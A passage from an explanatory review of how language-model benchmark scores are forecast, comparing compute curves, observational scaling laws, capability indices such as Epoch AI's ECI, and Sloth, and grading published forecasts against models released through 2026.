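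The components' advantage over compute also depends on where the researchers divide the models. With the default limit of 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, compute predicted three-digit subtraction with an error of 5.3 points, against 17.6 for three components. The components did better on the other three arithmetic tasks. Ruan and colleagues consider this version of the test too easy.

They also varied the share of models in the test set from 60% down to 5%, splitting the models by compute in some tests and by accuracy on the task in others. On average across these splits, three components predicted performance better than compute did in seven of the eight combinations of task and splitting rule. The exception was the Persian task with models split by compute. In one of the seven, word unscrambling with models split by accuracy, the two methods were practically tied.

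Both methods made poor forecasts for one further task, transliterating words into the International Phonetic Alphabet. The error was 65 points with compute and 31 points with three components. The researchers suggest that their input benchmarks may not cover the skills this task needs. A forecaster could not tell beforehand from the input scores that the forecasts would be poor.

The compute baseline in all these tests pools many model families, which makes it easier to beat than a curve for a single family. Ruan and colleagues also tested compute curves for single families. For Qwen1.5, compute predicted word unscrambling to within 1.8 points but missed the Persian task by 6.6. For OPT, compute predicted multiplication well but subtraction poorly. They conclude that a forecast for one family usually needs at least five models, and that even then its accuracy depends heavily on the task.

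### GPT-4 and Claude 2 on agent tasks

Ruan and colleagues also forecast scores on AgentBench and on AgentBoard, another collection of agent tasks. They replaced the base models with instruction-tuned ones, including closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and recalculated the components.

The researchers held out the best 10% of models on each benchmark because the closed models' compute is unknown, which ruled out a compute cutoff. The held-out models were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 alone on AgentBoard, and they scored more than 10 points above the others. With three components, the root-mean-square error was 1.5 points on AgentBench and 6.0 on AgentBoard.

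There is no compute-only baseline here, for the same reason. The method's clearest practical advantage is that it gives a forecast where a compute curve gives none. But one test held out only two models and the other only one, and the 10% share implies that each fit used perhaps ten to twenty models. When the researchers held out 20% of the models on AgentBench instead, the error rose from 1.5 to 7.6 points and the forecasts tended to be too low, so the 1.5 figure was probably somewhat lucky.

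The input scores were also less uniform than those for base models. Most of the closed models' scores came from their developers' reports, which may have used different prompts. Claude 2 had no HellaSwag or Winogrande score, so the researchers estimated both.

HumanEval had the largest weight on both agent benchmarks, followed by MMLU on AgentBench and GSM8K on AgentBoard. Programming ability plausibly helps with tasks that involve commands and code, but the weights are poor evidence of how much each skill contributes because there were so few models and the benchmark scores were so closely related.

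### Gains from chain-of-thought prompting

Chain-of-thought prompting means telling a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. This can greatly help a larger model but hurt a small one or make no difference to it, so a test on small models may give the wrong idea of its value. To forecast the gain, Ruan and colleagues fitted one curve to scores without the technique and another to scores with it, then took the difference.

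They used GSM8K as the target and removed it from the input benchmarks. The prompts with reasoning contained eight worked examples. For a Llama 2 model trained with a given amount of compute, the fitted curves imply:

| Compute | Direct answer | With chain of thought | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^23 FLOP | 7% | 19% | 12 points |
| 10^24 FLOP | 18% | 64% | 46 points |

At 10^22 FLOP the two curves almost meet, at about 3%. A developer who tried the technique only on models of that size would see hardly any benefit.

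The researchers also tested self-consistency, in which the model writes five chains of thought and the most common final answer is used as its answer. The curves imply that self-consistency scores about 4 points higher than a single sampled chain at 10^23 FLOP and 11 points higher at 10^24.

The fitting set again included models with up to 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, and scores on BBH are averaged over all its tasks and adjusted for guessing. The root-mean-square errors on the stronger models were as follows.

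| Target | Compute only | Three components |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K, direct answer | 6.1 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K, chain of thought | 19.2 | 6.9 |
| GSM8K, self-consistency | 19.5 | 7.5 |
| BBH, direct answer | 8.1 | 5.5 |
| BBH, chain of thought | 5.7 | 9.8 |

The components did much better than compute on GSM8K, but compute did better by about 4 points on BBH with chain of thought. Ruan and colleagues suggest that averaging over many tasks cancels some of the noise that normally makes compute a poor predictor. The case for the method is therefore stronger for single tasks than for broad averages. The comparison is slightly uneven because the compute baseline leaves out Mistral 7B and Mixtral.

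These are errors in the scores, and the error in the gain can be larger. If the forecast score is 3 points too high without chain of thought and 7 points too low with it, the forecast gain is 10 points too small.

### Testing fewer models

Fitting a curve for a new task means running that task on many existing models. To reduce the number of models needed, Ruan and colleagues looked for a small set of model families that would estimate the curve's weights almost as well as all 47 models. They searched every combination of families within a limit on the number of models and chose the one with the lowest expected prediction error. This calculation needs only the models' component values, not their scores on the new task.

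With 12 carefully selected models, the error on GSM8K with chain of thought was 11.0 points, compared with 6.9 for all 47 models and 22.6 for 12 models chosen at random. The comparison with random choice is rough because it rests on a single draw. Selection clearly helped, but Ruan and colleagues somewhat overstate the result when they say that 12 models maintain the overall accuracy.

### Untrained models, contamination and the ceiling

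To estimate an untrained model's components from planned compute, a forecaster must assume values for the family's efficiency and starting level. In the example with P = 0.5, suppose the developer plans a successor with ten times the compute. If P rises by 2 per tenfold compute, as it does for Llama 2, the forecast is σ(2.5), or 92%. If it rises by only 1, the forecast is 82%. The forecaster can't determine which slope is right from one existing model.

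If the family already has several sizes, the forecaster can fit a line through them, but this is close to ordinary compute scaling and has the same shortage of data points. Ruan and colleagues say that observational scaling applies mainly to questions about finished base models, such as how they will respond to a new prompting technique. They also note that efficiency can vary within a family, which would make a line through its members unreliable.

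The equations contain no term for contamination. If a model has seen HumanEval's answers in training, its HumanEval score overstates its ability, and forecasts based on that score will tend to be too high. In the AgentBench formula, a HumanEval score inflated by 10 points adds 0.26 to the logit, which raises a 40% forecast to about 46%. If the target benchmark's questions leaked instead, the forecast will tend to be too low. The Phi family is an outlier on a compute curve, but benchmark scores alone can't show whether an unusually high score reflects better training or leaked questions.

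The curve also assumes that a sufficiently capable model will get everything right. Ruan and colleagues write it for the error rate,

error = h·σ(β·S + α)

where β and α have the opposite signs from those in the accuracy formula. As capability grows, the sigmoid tends to zero and so does the error, regardless of h. The parameter h can raise the floor but can't lower the ceiling, which stays at 100%. At a logit of 4 with h = 1, the forecast is 98%, even if mistakes in the answer key mean that no model can score above 90%.

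The agent backtests provide little evidence about this assumption, because the highest scores in them were at most about 50%. Some models scored nearly 100% on the arithmetic tasks, but arithmetic answers are easy to check. A forecaster who applies the same curve to a benchmark with doubtful answers would have to estimate a lower ceiling from other evidence.

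## Capability indices and other latent-score models

Ruan and colleagues could extract principal components because their table had scores for nearly every model on every benchmark. Few tables are that complete, because researchers rarely run old, easy benchmarks on the newest models and developers choose which results to publish. A latent-score model estimates a hidden ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each benchmark from whatever scores exist, so it can place two AI models on the same scale even if they have no benchmark in common.

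### One scale for many benchmarks

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, researchers from Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, and from Google DeepMind use the formula

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50% on it. The slope reflects how much the benchmark's tasks differ in difficulty. The curve is steep if the tasks are about equally hard, because a model that can solve one can solve most of the others.

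A small example shows how a shared benchmark links two models. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, and the easier one has a difficulty of 0. Model A scores 88% on the easier one, so its capability is ln(0.88/0.12), or 2.0. It scores 50% on the harder one, so that benchmark's difficulty is also 2.0. Model B has taken only the harder benchmark and scores 73%, which puts its capability at 2.0 + ln(0.73/0.27), or 3.0. The formula predicts that Model B would score σ(3.0), or 95%, on the easier benchmark. Real scores don't fit the formula exactly, so the researchers choose all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to minimise the squared error, with a small penalty on large values.

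Benchmark scores alone don't determine the scale for capability and difficulty. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. The researchers therefore set Winogrande's slope to 1 and its difficulty to 0. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, which corresponds to an expected Winogrande score of 83%, and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting has a capability of 2.65, which corresponds to 93%. A capability of 0 corresponds to 50%, the score expected from random guessing.

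The data consist of 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The formula has 253 free parameters once the scale is fixed, so there are only about five scores per parameter. The researchers leave out any model with three or fewer scores.

Item response theory applies nearly the same formula to single exam questions. The researchers use whole-benchmark scores because answers to individual questions are often unavailable. As a result, splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would about double its weight in the fit without adding any data.

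### Forecasting a score from the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a regularly updated version of this model. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the same formula, with a scale that puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A Bayesian fit gives a distribution of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope, and a model's published ECI is the mean of its capability distribution. The fit uses only benchmark scores, so it makes no assumption about how capability depends on compute or release date.

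To forecast an unseen score, a forecaster puts the model's ECI into the curve for the target benchmark. Epoch AI gives the parameters for two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. Suppose a new model has an ECI of 148 and nobody has run either test on it. The forecasts are

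WeirdML: σ(0.08 × (148 − 145.4)) = σ(0.208) = 55%

ARC-AGI: σ(0.21 × (148 − 145.4)) = σ(0.546) = 63%

Now suppose the 90% interval for the model's ECI runs from 145 to 151.

| ECI | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 148 | 55% | 63% |
| 151 | 61% | 76% |

The same uncertainty about the index produces a 12-point range of predicted scores on WeirdML and a 28-point range on ARC-AGI. On a steep benchmark, small differences in capability near the benchmark's difficulty produce large differences in score, which separates models well but makes their scores harder to forecast.

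Scores also scatter around the curve. Epoch AI models this scatter with the standard deviation

2σ_b√(μ(1 − μ))

where μ is the expected score and σ_b is a noise level estimated for each benchmark. If σ_b is 0.1, a forecast of 63% has a standard deviation of 9.7 points and a forecast of 95% has one of 4.4. For ARC-AGI in the example, the two sources of uncertainty together give a standard deviation of about 13 points if they are independent. A 90% interval for the score would then run from roughly 41% to 85%.

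An ECI value therefore narrows the range of likely scores on a benchmark but doesn't determine the exact score, and the same value implies very different scores on benchmarks of different difficulty. For example, GPT-5 mini at its medium reasoning setting, which Epoch AI lists with an ECI of 142, scored 78% on the mock AIME and 19% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

To test the method, a forecaster has to estimate the model's ECI without the target score, because otherwise the forecast is partly based on the score it is meant to predict. Recording which version of the index was used also helps, because Epoch AI warns that values can shift slightly with each new fit, even for models with no new scores.

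### How well one number predicts the scores

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* includes a tenfold cross-validation, which predicts each tenth of the scores from the rest. The sigmoid model's reported mean squared error of 0.0098 corresponds to a root-mean-square error of 9.9 percentage points. This is probably the cross-validated error, because the model-selection statistics beside it imply an error of only about 7 points on the scores used for fitting. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% did about as well, with an error of 9.7 points.

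Predicting held-out scores is weaker evidence for forecasting than a test on later models. Unless the researchers split the scores by date, models released after the held-out one helped to determine the benchmark curves. Scores also aren't missing from a table at random. For example, a developer may withhold a disappointing result. Epoch AI tries to limit the effect of selective reporting by running some benchmarks itself and by using independent leaderboards, which include unflattering scores too.

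A new benchmark's difficulty and slope are hard to estimate when all the models tested so far score close to zero, because many combinations of the two fit almost equally well. The researchers think that, for this reason, their fit overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Forecasts for stronger models on those benchmarks would tend to be too low.

The researchers also tried to predict models' time horizons, which were not in the table. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. Using a randomly chosen 60% of the models with published time horizons, they fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon. On the other 40%, the line accounted for 85% of the variation. The score on GPQA Diamond alone accounted for 75%, and the median for single benchmarks was 62% across the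 18 with enough data. FrontierMath reached 97%, but with only about ten models, so that result is weak evidence. Combining benchmarks probably helped, since errors specific to one test partly cancel out.

### From compute to capability

For an untrained model, the forecaster has to predict the capability as well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* relates capability to training compute F within a model family by

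C = k ln F + b

where b depends on the quality of the training recipe. The researchers estimated k from three families with four models each. Ten times the compute adds k × ln 10, or 2.3k, to capability.

Suppose a model scores 50% on a benchmark with a slope of 2, and its developer plans a successor with ten times the compute and the same recipe.

| Source of k | k | Capability gained | Forecast score |
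| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 63% |
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.41 | 70% |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 72% |
| All models together | 0.22 | 0.51 | 73% |

The researchers expect the last value of k to be too high, because pooling all the models attributes some of the gains from better recipes to compute. The spread among the three Llama families is nearly as large a problem for a forecaster, and the researchers could not explain why Llama 3.1's value was so low.

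### Sloth: shared skills and family efficiency

*Sloth* (Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024) includes the relationship between training and capability in its statistical model and allows several skills instead of one. It is meant to forecast the benchmark scores of a family's larger models from those of its smallest.

In the simplest version, the expected score of a model from family i on benchmark j is

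floor_j + (1 − floor_j)·σ(λ_j·θ_i + b_j)

θ_i is a short list of skill levels, and λ_j gives the weight of each skill on the benchmark. Each skill k depends on the number of parameters s and the number of training tokens t:

θ_ik = a_ik + β_k1 ln s + β_k2 ln t + β_k3 (ln s)(ln t)

All families share the same β values and differ only in a_ik, the family's efficiency in skill k. The last term lets the benefit of more parameters depend on the amount of training data. Since parameters and tokens enter separately, two models with the same training compute can have different skills.

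Suppose that ten times the parameters, with the same data, raises a single skill by 0.8. If the scores of the smallest model in a family put its skill at 0.2, a model ten times as large should have a skill of 1.0. On a four-option test with λ = 1.5 and b = 0, the predicted score rises from 68% for the small model to 86% for the large one. The forecaster doesn't need to know why the family is efficient, because the small model's 0.2 already includes the effect of good data or tuning. The forecast will be wrong if that effect changes with model size.

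Sloth with three skills needs only three parameters for each new model family, whereas a separate intercept and slope for each of 12 benchmarks would need 24. Maia Polo and colleagues tested Sloth on the 12 benchmarks of the two Open LLM Leaderboards, with data from 30 model families. For each family in turn, they fitted Sloth to the other families and that family's smallest model, then predicted the scores of the family's remaining models.

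Sloth often had smaller errors than the alternatives, which included Owen's single curve in compute and a version of Ruan and colleagues' method that predicts the components from compute. But its errors were only similar to, or somewhat lower than, those of a version that used parameters and tokens without shared skills. Using few skills is therefore useful mainly because it simplifies the model without reducing accuracy. The gain over compute curves may come as much from counting parameters and tokens separately as from the shared skills.

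In the three-skill model, Maia Polo and colleagues used the weights to name the skills reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. Reasoning depended mostly on model size, while knowledge rose strongly with both size and training data. These names are tentative because different sets of skills and weights can produce exactly the same predictions. The researchers chose the set that was easiest to interpret, and the instruction-following interpretation no longer held when the model had four skills.

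Sloth also forecasts tasks outside the leaderboards. To predict Llama 3 70B's score on HumanEval, it estimates the model's skills without using any of the model's scores, then applies a curve fitted to other models' skills and HumanEval results. The paper describes the accuracy as decent. For AgentBench, which had fewer results, it omits the family efficiencies to avoid overfitting. Sloth usually needs at least one tested model from the family, so it is of little use for a developer's first model or after a major change in the training recipe.

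### Model size and measurement error

Kearns objects that principal components mostly track model size and ignore measurement error, and also criticises the factor models that psychologists use for human abilities. Some researchers have applied these factor models directly to AI benchmarks, but the factor models don't account for model size. Leaving out size is reasonable for people, whose test results don't depend on it. A language model's size affects almost every score, so the largest factor may mostly reflect the number of parameters.

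Factor models do allow for measurement error, however. They write each score as

score = weight × ability + error

with a separate amount of error for each benchmark. If one benchmark's scores vary widely for reasons unrelated to the others, the factor model can assign that variation to the error term. Principal component analysis looks for variation of any kind, so it may give the noisy benchmark a large weight.

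Kearns's structured capabilities model combines factor models with scaling laws. It uses a language model's size to help predict its capabilities, and those capabilities to predict its benchmark scores, allowing for error. Kearns fitted it to Open LLM Leaderboard results and compared it with observational scaling laws on BIG-Bench Hard tasks held out from the fit. He reports that it predicted scores on those tasks more accurately, and that it no longer had a dominant factor that looked like size. All the held-out tasks come from the same collection, so the comparison is only modest evidence that the advantage would carry over to other kinds of task, such as agent tasks.

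His claim that the dominant factor stands for size is plausible for a leaderboard with thousands of models of very different sizes, but a general factor can also reflect how efficiently developers use their compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4 with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Unlike a measure of size, a single capability score can reflect such differences in efficiency.

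A forecaster can check whether two models with the same index but different sizes get the same score on a new test. If larger models do better on some tests at the same index value, the forecaster should include size as a separate input for those tests.

### How many dimensions

Taking logits of the index formula gives

logit(score) = α_b C_m − α_b D_b

The formula is a simple kind of matrix completion, a family of methods that fill gaps in a table by assuming that a few hidden numbers per row and column explain its entries. With K abilities per model instead of one, the right-hand side becomes a sum of K products minus a constant for the benchmark. More abilities can describe specialised models, but each one adds a number to estimate for every model. The ECI requires only four usable scores per model, which is too few to estimate three or four abilities with any confidence.

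Earlier studies cited by Maia Polo and colleagues found different numbers of factors. Ilić (2023) extracted one general factor, and Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three distinct but correlated factors. The studies used different models and benchmarks, so their results don't necessarily conflict. A table that mixes very weak and very strong models will have a large general factor, because the strong models score higher on nearly every benchmark.

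Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the data behind the ECI. It covers benchmarks from 2023 onward and models with at least eight scores, and fills in missing scores from the five most similar cases. The first principal component explained about half the variance, compared with nearly 80% in Ruan and colleagues' table of base models. Of the remaining components, only the second stood out from those of random tables of the same shape, and only slightly.

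That component had positive weights on tests of computer use and office tasks, and negative weights on video understanding, visual physics and the hardest mathematics problems. The five models with the highest values were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. This pattern matches Anthropic's known emphasis on agentic coding, which is a reason to pay attention to the component even though it is close to the noise. Some doubt remains because missing scores were filled in from similar models, which could exaggerate how alike one developer's models are.

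Predictions based on a general factor can be off by many points even when the factor explains most of the variance in scores. If scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 points across models and the factor explains 80% of the variance, the unexplained part has a standard deviation of 20 × √0.2, or about 9 points. If the factor explains half the variance, the unexplained part has a standard deviation of about 14 points. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, with 0.79 for pairs within a category such as mathematics and 0.68 for pairs across categories. At a correlation of 0.73, the ranking on one benchmark accounts for only about 53% of the variation in the ranking on another.

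The formula's errors matter most among leading models. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the top ten models were within about 0.2 capability units, or roughly 5 or 6 ECI points. On WeirdML, that gap changes the expected score by at most about 12 points, not much more than the formula's typical error. The formula underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on SWE-bench Verified and overestimated Gemini 2.0 Flash's. On GeoBench, which tests models on images, it tended to underestimate Gemini models and overestimate Claude models.

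There is also disagreement about why a general factor exists. Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" explanation, in which one underlying ability improves performance on everything, with a "contingent" one, in which developers work separately on many abilities because customers want them all. Both would produce similar past scores, but they imply different forecasts for an unusual benchmark. If the deep explanation is right, a model's index should predict its score on a kind of task no developer has worked on, whereas under the contingent one the forecast would probably be too high. The second component is slight evidence for the contingent explanation. A better test would use a new benchmark unlike anything in the training data, but outsiders don't know what the training data contain.

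A forecaster can allow for specialisation without fitting a model with several dimensions. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general fit and re-estimates an AI model's capability from its scores in one field. For example, an AI model might have a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160. On a mathematics benchmark with a difficulty of 155 and a slope of 0.1, the general ECI gives a forecast of 50% and the mathematics ECI gives 62%.

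The gap between a model's domain index and its general index can change from one model to the next. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude did better on software engineering than their general ECI implied. They did worse in mathematics, but the mathematics ECI scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general scores, so a forecaster who subtracted the older models' shortfall would have predicted too low a score. A domain index also uses less data, sometimes only two benchmarks, so part of the apparent specialisation may be noise.

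## How the forecasts fared on later releases

Most of the errors reported so far come from backtests, and there is less evidence from models released after the forecast. That evidence includes preregistered forecasts and published forecasts, which name a score for a future date but may leave doubt about how to grade them. It also includes calculations made after the event, which extend an old trend to a model whose score is already known. These calculations are weaker evidence even when they use only old data, because whoever makes them can pick the trend and starting point that work best.

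### The preregistered test of observational scaling laws

In May 2024 Ruan and colleagues published eleven fitted formulas with all their weights, and promised to report after four months how well the formulas worked on new models. By 1 September they had collected 20 newer base models from 8 families, including Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and DeepSeek V2. The largest, Llama 3.1 405B, was trained with about 450 times as much compute as the usual limit for the fitting set.

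The formulas take other benchmark scores as inputs, so the test measured whether the relation between those scores and the target task still held for a new generation of models. It did not test a forecast of how capable those models would be.

Ruan and colleagues report that the formulas extrapolated accurately to the new models, including Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2-72B, on the four BIG-Bench tasks called emergent. They also tested the formulas for GSM8K and call those forecasts reasonable. They describe the weakest forecasts, for plain prompting without chain of thought, as "a bit off" but still in line with the general trend. Even for these, the benchmark components predicted the scores better than training compute did.

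This is good evidence that the formulas were not merely fitted to quirks of the original 77 models, but the test was fairly small. Models from the same family are made in mostly the same way, so 20 models from 8 families provide fewer than 20 independent checks, and all of them came out within four months. The commitment also didn't specify how large an error would count as a failure, and the list of registered formulas doesn't include the compute curves used for comparison. The new models were base models, so the test could not cover the registered formulas for AgentBench and AgentBoard, which apply to instruction-tuned models.

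The registered formulas will also stop working once models do well enough on the inputs. For plain prompting on GSM8K, the formula gives the logit as

1.53 MMLU + 1.30 ARC-Challenge + 1.22 HellaSwag + 0.75 Winogrande + 0.16 TruthfulQA + 0.13 XWinograd + 1.92 HumanEval − 5.97

A model with 100% on all seven inputs gets a logit of 1.04, or a forecast of 74%. The same calculation gives 99% for chain-of-thought prompting, but only 62% for AgentBench and 59% for AgentBoard. A model could keep improving at agent tasks after nearly reaching 100% on the inputs, but its forecasts would barely rise. The forecaster would then need harder input benchmarks and a new fit to replace the preregistered one.

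Ruan and colleagues did make new fits for three harder benchmarks from the second Open LLM Leaderboard: GPQA, MATH and BBH. These are backtests, because the researchers chose the targets and fitted the curves after the May formulas. They left out IFEval and MuSR, on which the existing open models showed too little ability, and MMLU-Pro, which would have been too easy to predict from MMLU. They report reasonable forecasts for larger models and smaller errors than with compute. The harder tests also needed more capable models in the fitting set. (The paper prints the compute limits as 16.8, 25.2 and 8.4 × 10^21 FLOP, but describes them as larger than usual, so the exponent is probably a misprint for 10^22.)

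### From release date to Elo rating to benchmark

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways to predict a frontier model's score from its release date or training compute. Two used a sigmoid to predict the score directly. The other four used a straight line to predict either PC-1 or the model's Chatbot Arena Elo rating, then a sigmoid to convert that number into a score.

For the backtest on 38 leaderboard models, they sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size and predicted each group from all the earlier ones. The root-mean-square errors for frontier models, in percentage points, were:

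| Route to the benchmark score | From training compute | From release date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The compute figures already include a correction for small models trained on unusually large amounts of text. All four straight lines accounted for more than 91% of the variation among frontier models, but forecasting from compute through Elo produced by far the largest error. Each test group had so few frontier models that one or two inaccurate forecasts could produce an error this large.

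Some of the scores in the backtest also look wrong. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct has 1% on MATH Level 5, while the older Qwen2-72B-Instruct has 38%, probably because the leaderboard failed to read the newer model's answers. Low scores like this one don't count as frontier results, but they affect the sigmoid because Pimpale and colleagues fitted it to all models.

The actual forecasts used the route from release date through Elo, which came second in the backtest. Developers no longer published training compute for most frontier models, and many models lacked some of the benchmark scores needed for PC-1, but nearly all had an Elo rating. Elo also has no upper limit, while PC-1 stops rising once models have near-perfect scores on all its benchmarks. However, an Elo rating only has meaning relative to the other models in the pool, so a forecast rating for 2026 describes a model that would beat the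 models of early 2025 by a certain margin.

The targets were three agent benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs), Cybench (tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions) and RE-Bench (machine-learning research engineering). None had been in the backtest, and a model's success in conversation only imperfectly predicts its success as an agent. For example, in the data for SWE-bench Verified, o1-mini has an Elo rating of 1306 and solves 18% of the problems, while the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a lower rating, 1284, but solves 33%.

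### Grading the forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues made two forecasts each for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. One was for simple agents, which had a command line, a Python shell, a file editor and at most 50 messages per task. The other was for the best publicly reported agents, with any scaffold. For RE-Bench they made only the simple-agent forecast, using scores from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR had not put much effort into improving its agents.

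Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the best scores at the end of 2025, almost exactly the date the forecasts were for. It also reports the median forecast of 421 survey respondents, mostly followers of the AI Digest newsletter, who predicted the same scores about a year ahead. The formula can therefore be compared with informed human judgement.

| Benchmark | Formula, simple agents | Formula, best agents | Survey median | Best score, end of 2025 |
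| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The best-agent forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 87%, which was 6.1 points too high. (The paper's list of contributions gives the forecast as 85%, which would be 4.1 points too high.) The formula was only slightly more accurate than a forecast of no further progress, which would have been 9.2 points too low, since OpenAI's o3 had already reached 71.7%.

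The error also looks small when measured in time. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) lists 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and 87.6% for Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released on 16 April 2026. Scores therefore reached the forecast level at most three and a half months late.

Others overestimated progress on this benchmark too. *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, so the forecast was 10.5 points too high after only a few months. In February, the prediction for the end of 2025 on Metaculus, a forecasting website, was 77.3%. This was closer than the formula's prediction, but it came from only four people. Faulty questions could have held scores down, though Epoch AI doubts that they explain the whole shortfall.

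The 54% forecast for simple agents is harder to grade. The 80.9% figure is a best reported score, so comparing it with the forecast would mix progress in the models with gains from a better scaffold. A better scaffold raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by nearly 30 points. A fair test would run the original simple scaffold on a model from the end of 2025, but no such result seems to have been published.

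On Cybench, the best-agent forecast was 16 points too low. The two Cybench forecasts were only 11 points apart, compared with 33 on SWE-bench Verified, and Pimpale and colleagues suspected that few people had yet tried hard to build good Cybench agents. One likely reason for the low forecast is that more people did so during 2025, which would have made scores rise faster than a curve fitted to the earlier results. The survey's median was 20 points too low. Epoch AI found that many respondents had expected developers to hold back high scores on a cybersecurity test, a possibility the formula did not account for.

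RE-Bench scores a model's result on a scale where the starting code counts as 0 and the work of human experts counts as 1. The actual score was 0.40 above the forecast. Not all of that gap is progress, because the two sources seem to measure slightly different things. Pimpale and colleagues put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 0.51, while Epoch AI puts it at 0.61. The final score also covers only five of the seven tasks. Even so, the best model probably reached the expert level about a year earlier than the formula's central estimate of December 2026. That is inside the 95% interval, which was wide enough, from August 2025 to May 2033, to include nearly any outcome.

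The formula did slightly better than the survey on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench and much worse on RE-Bench. Three benchmarks are too few to tell which method is more accurate. The survey's median forecast was 12.6 points too low on OSWorld, a test of computer use, and 0.7 points too low on FrontierMath. The formula did not cover either of these benchmarks.

Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because nearly all the models in their data predated reasoning training. The forecasts were too low for Cybench and RE-Bench but not for SWE-bench Verified, so raising all three to allow for faster progress would have made the SWE-bench Verified forecast worse.

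### Extending the ECI trend to September 2026

No one seems to have published a forecast of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for September 2026 in advance, but it is easy to work out what the earlier trend implied. From data up to December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best ECI score had been rising by about 15 points a year since April 2024. GPT-5.2 Pro, released on 11 December 2025, had an ECI of 154.7. OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6 Astra 266 days later, on 3 September 2026. The trend gives

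154.7 + 15 × 266/365 = 165.6

Epoch AI puts GPT-6 Astra at 167, so the residual is +1.4 points, or about five weeks of progress at the earlier rate. Values can change by up to a point between Epoch AI's tables. A later table lists GPT-5.2 Pro at 155.07 (90% interval 153.0 to 157.2), and using that value would reduce the residual to about 1. An error of this size is within the uncertainty of the index. Near the middle of a benchmark's curve, 1.4 ECI points correspond to about 7 percentage points on ARC-AGI and about 3 on WeirdML.

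The result doesn't depend much on the starting point. Starting from GPT-5 (150, August 2025) gives 166.1, and starting from Gemini 3 Pro (153.06, November 2025) gives 164.9. Four other models set a new record between December 2025 and June 2026, and each came within 1.2 points of the line from GPT-5.2 Pro.

The choice of period matters far more. In June 2024 a forecaster could have drawn a line from GPT-4 (126.2, March 2023) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.0). That line rises by 3.0 points a year and reaches 134.4 in December 2025, more than 20 points below GPT-5.2 Pro. A more careful fit to the same period would also have missed the acceleration that came with reasoning models. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. The trend worked from December 2025 to September 2026 because the rate of progress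 stayed about the same, and the calculation could not have shown in advance that it would.

This calculation tests a trend over time, not a compute law, since it doesn't use GPT-6 Astra's training compute.

### Closed frontier models of 2025 and 2026

No one appears to have published a preregistered test of a compute curve or an observational scaling law on the closed frontier models of 2025 and 2026. For compute, the closest analysis is by Zhang and colleagues, who fitted their capability boundary on GPQA Diamond to frontier models with known compute, many of them closed. The sigmoid looked much like the more flexible I-spline, which suggests that its shape is adequate for these models. But they already had the scores, so the analysis was not a forecast.

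The gap exists for compute curves because outsiders can't put a model into the formula if its developer doesn't publish its compute. They could register a range of compute estimates in advance, but the forecast's accuracy would then depend partly on those estimates. Observational scaling laws don't require compute figures. A researcher could publish a formula today, wait for the next closed model's scores on the input benchmarks, and calculate the forecast before anyone runs the target test, though selective reporting would still be a problem.

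The strongest kind of test therefore covers only open base models from the summer of 2024. For closed models, the evidence is published forecasts based on dates or human judgement, and calculations like the one for the ECI.

### The record

Errors with a plus or minus sign are residuals (actual minus forecast). The table also includes two backtests from earlier sections: the stability test of capability boundaries and Bhagia and colleagues' model ladder.

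| Method | Kind of evidence | Information used | Target | Lead time | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
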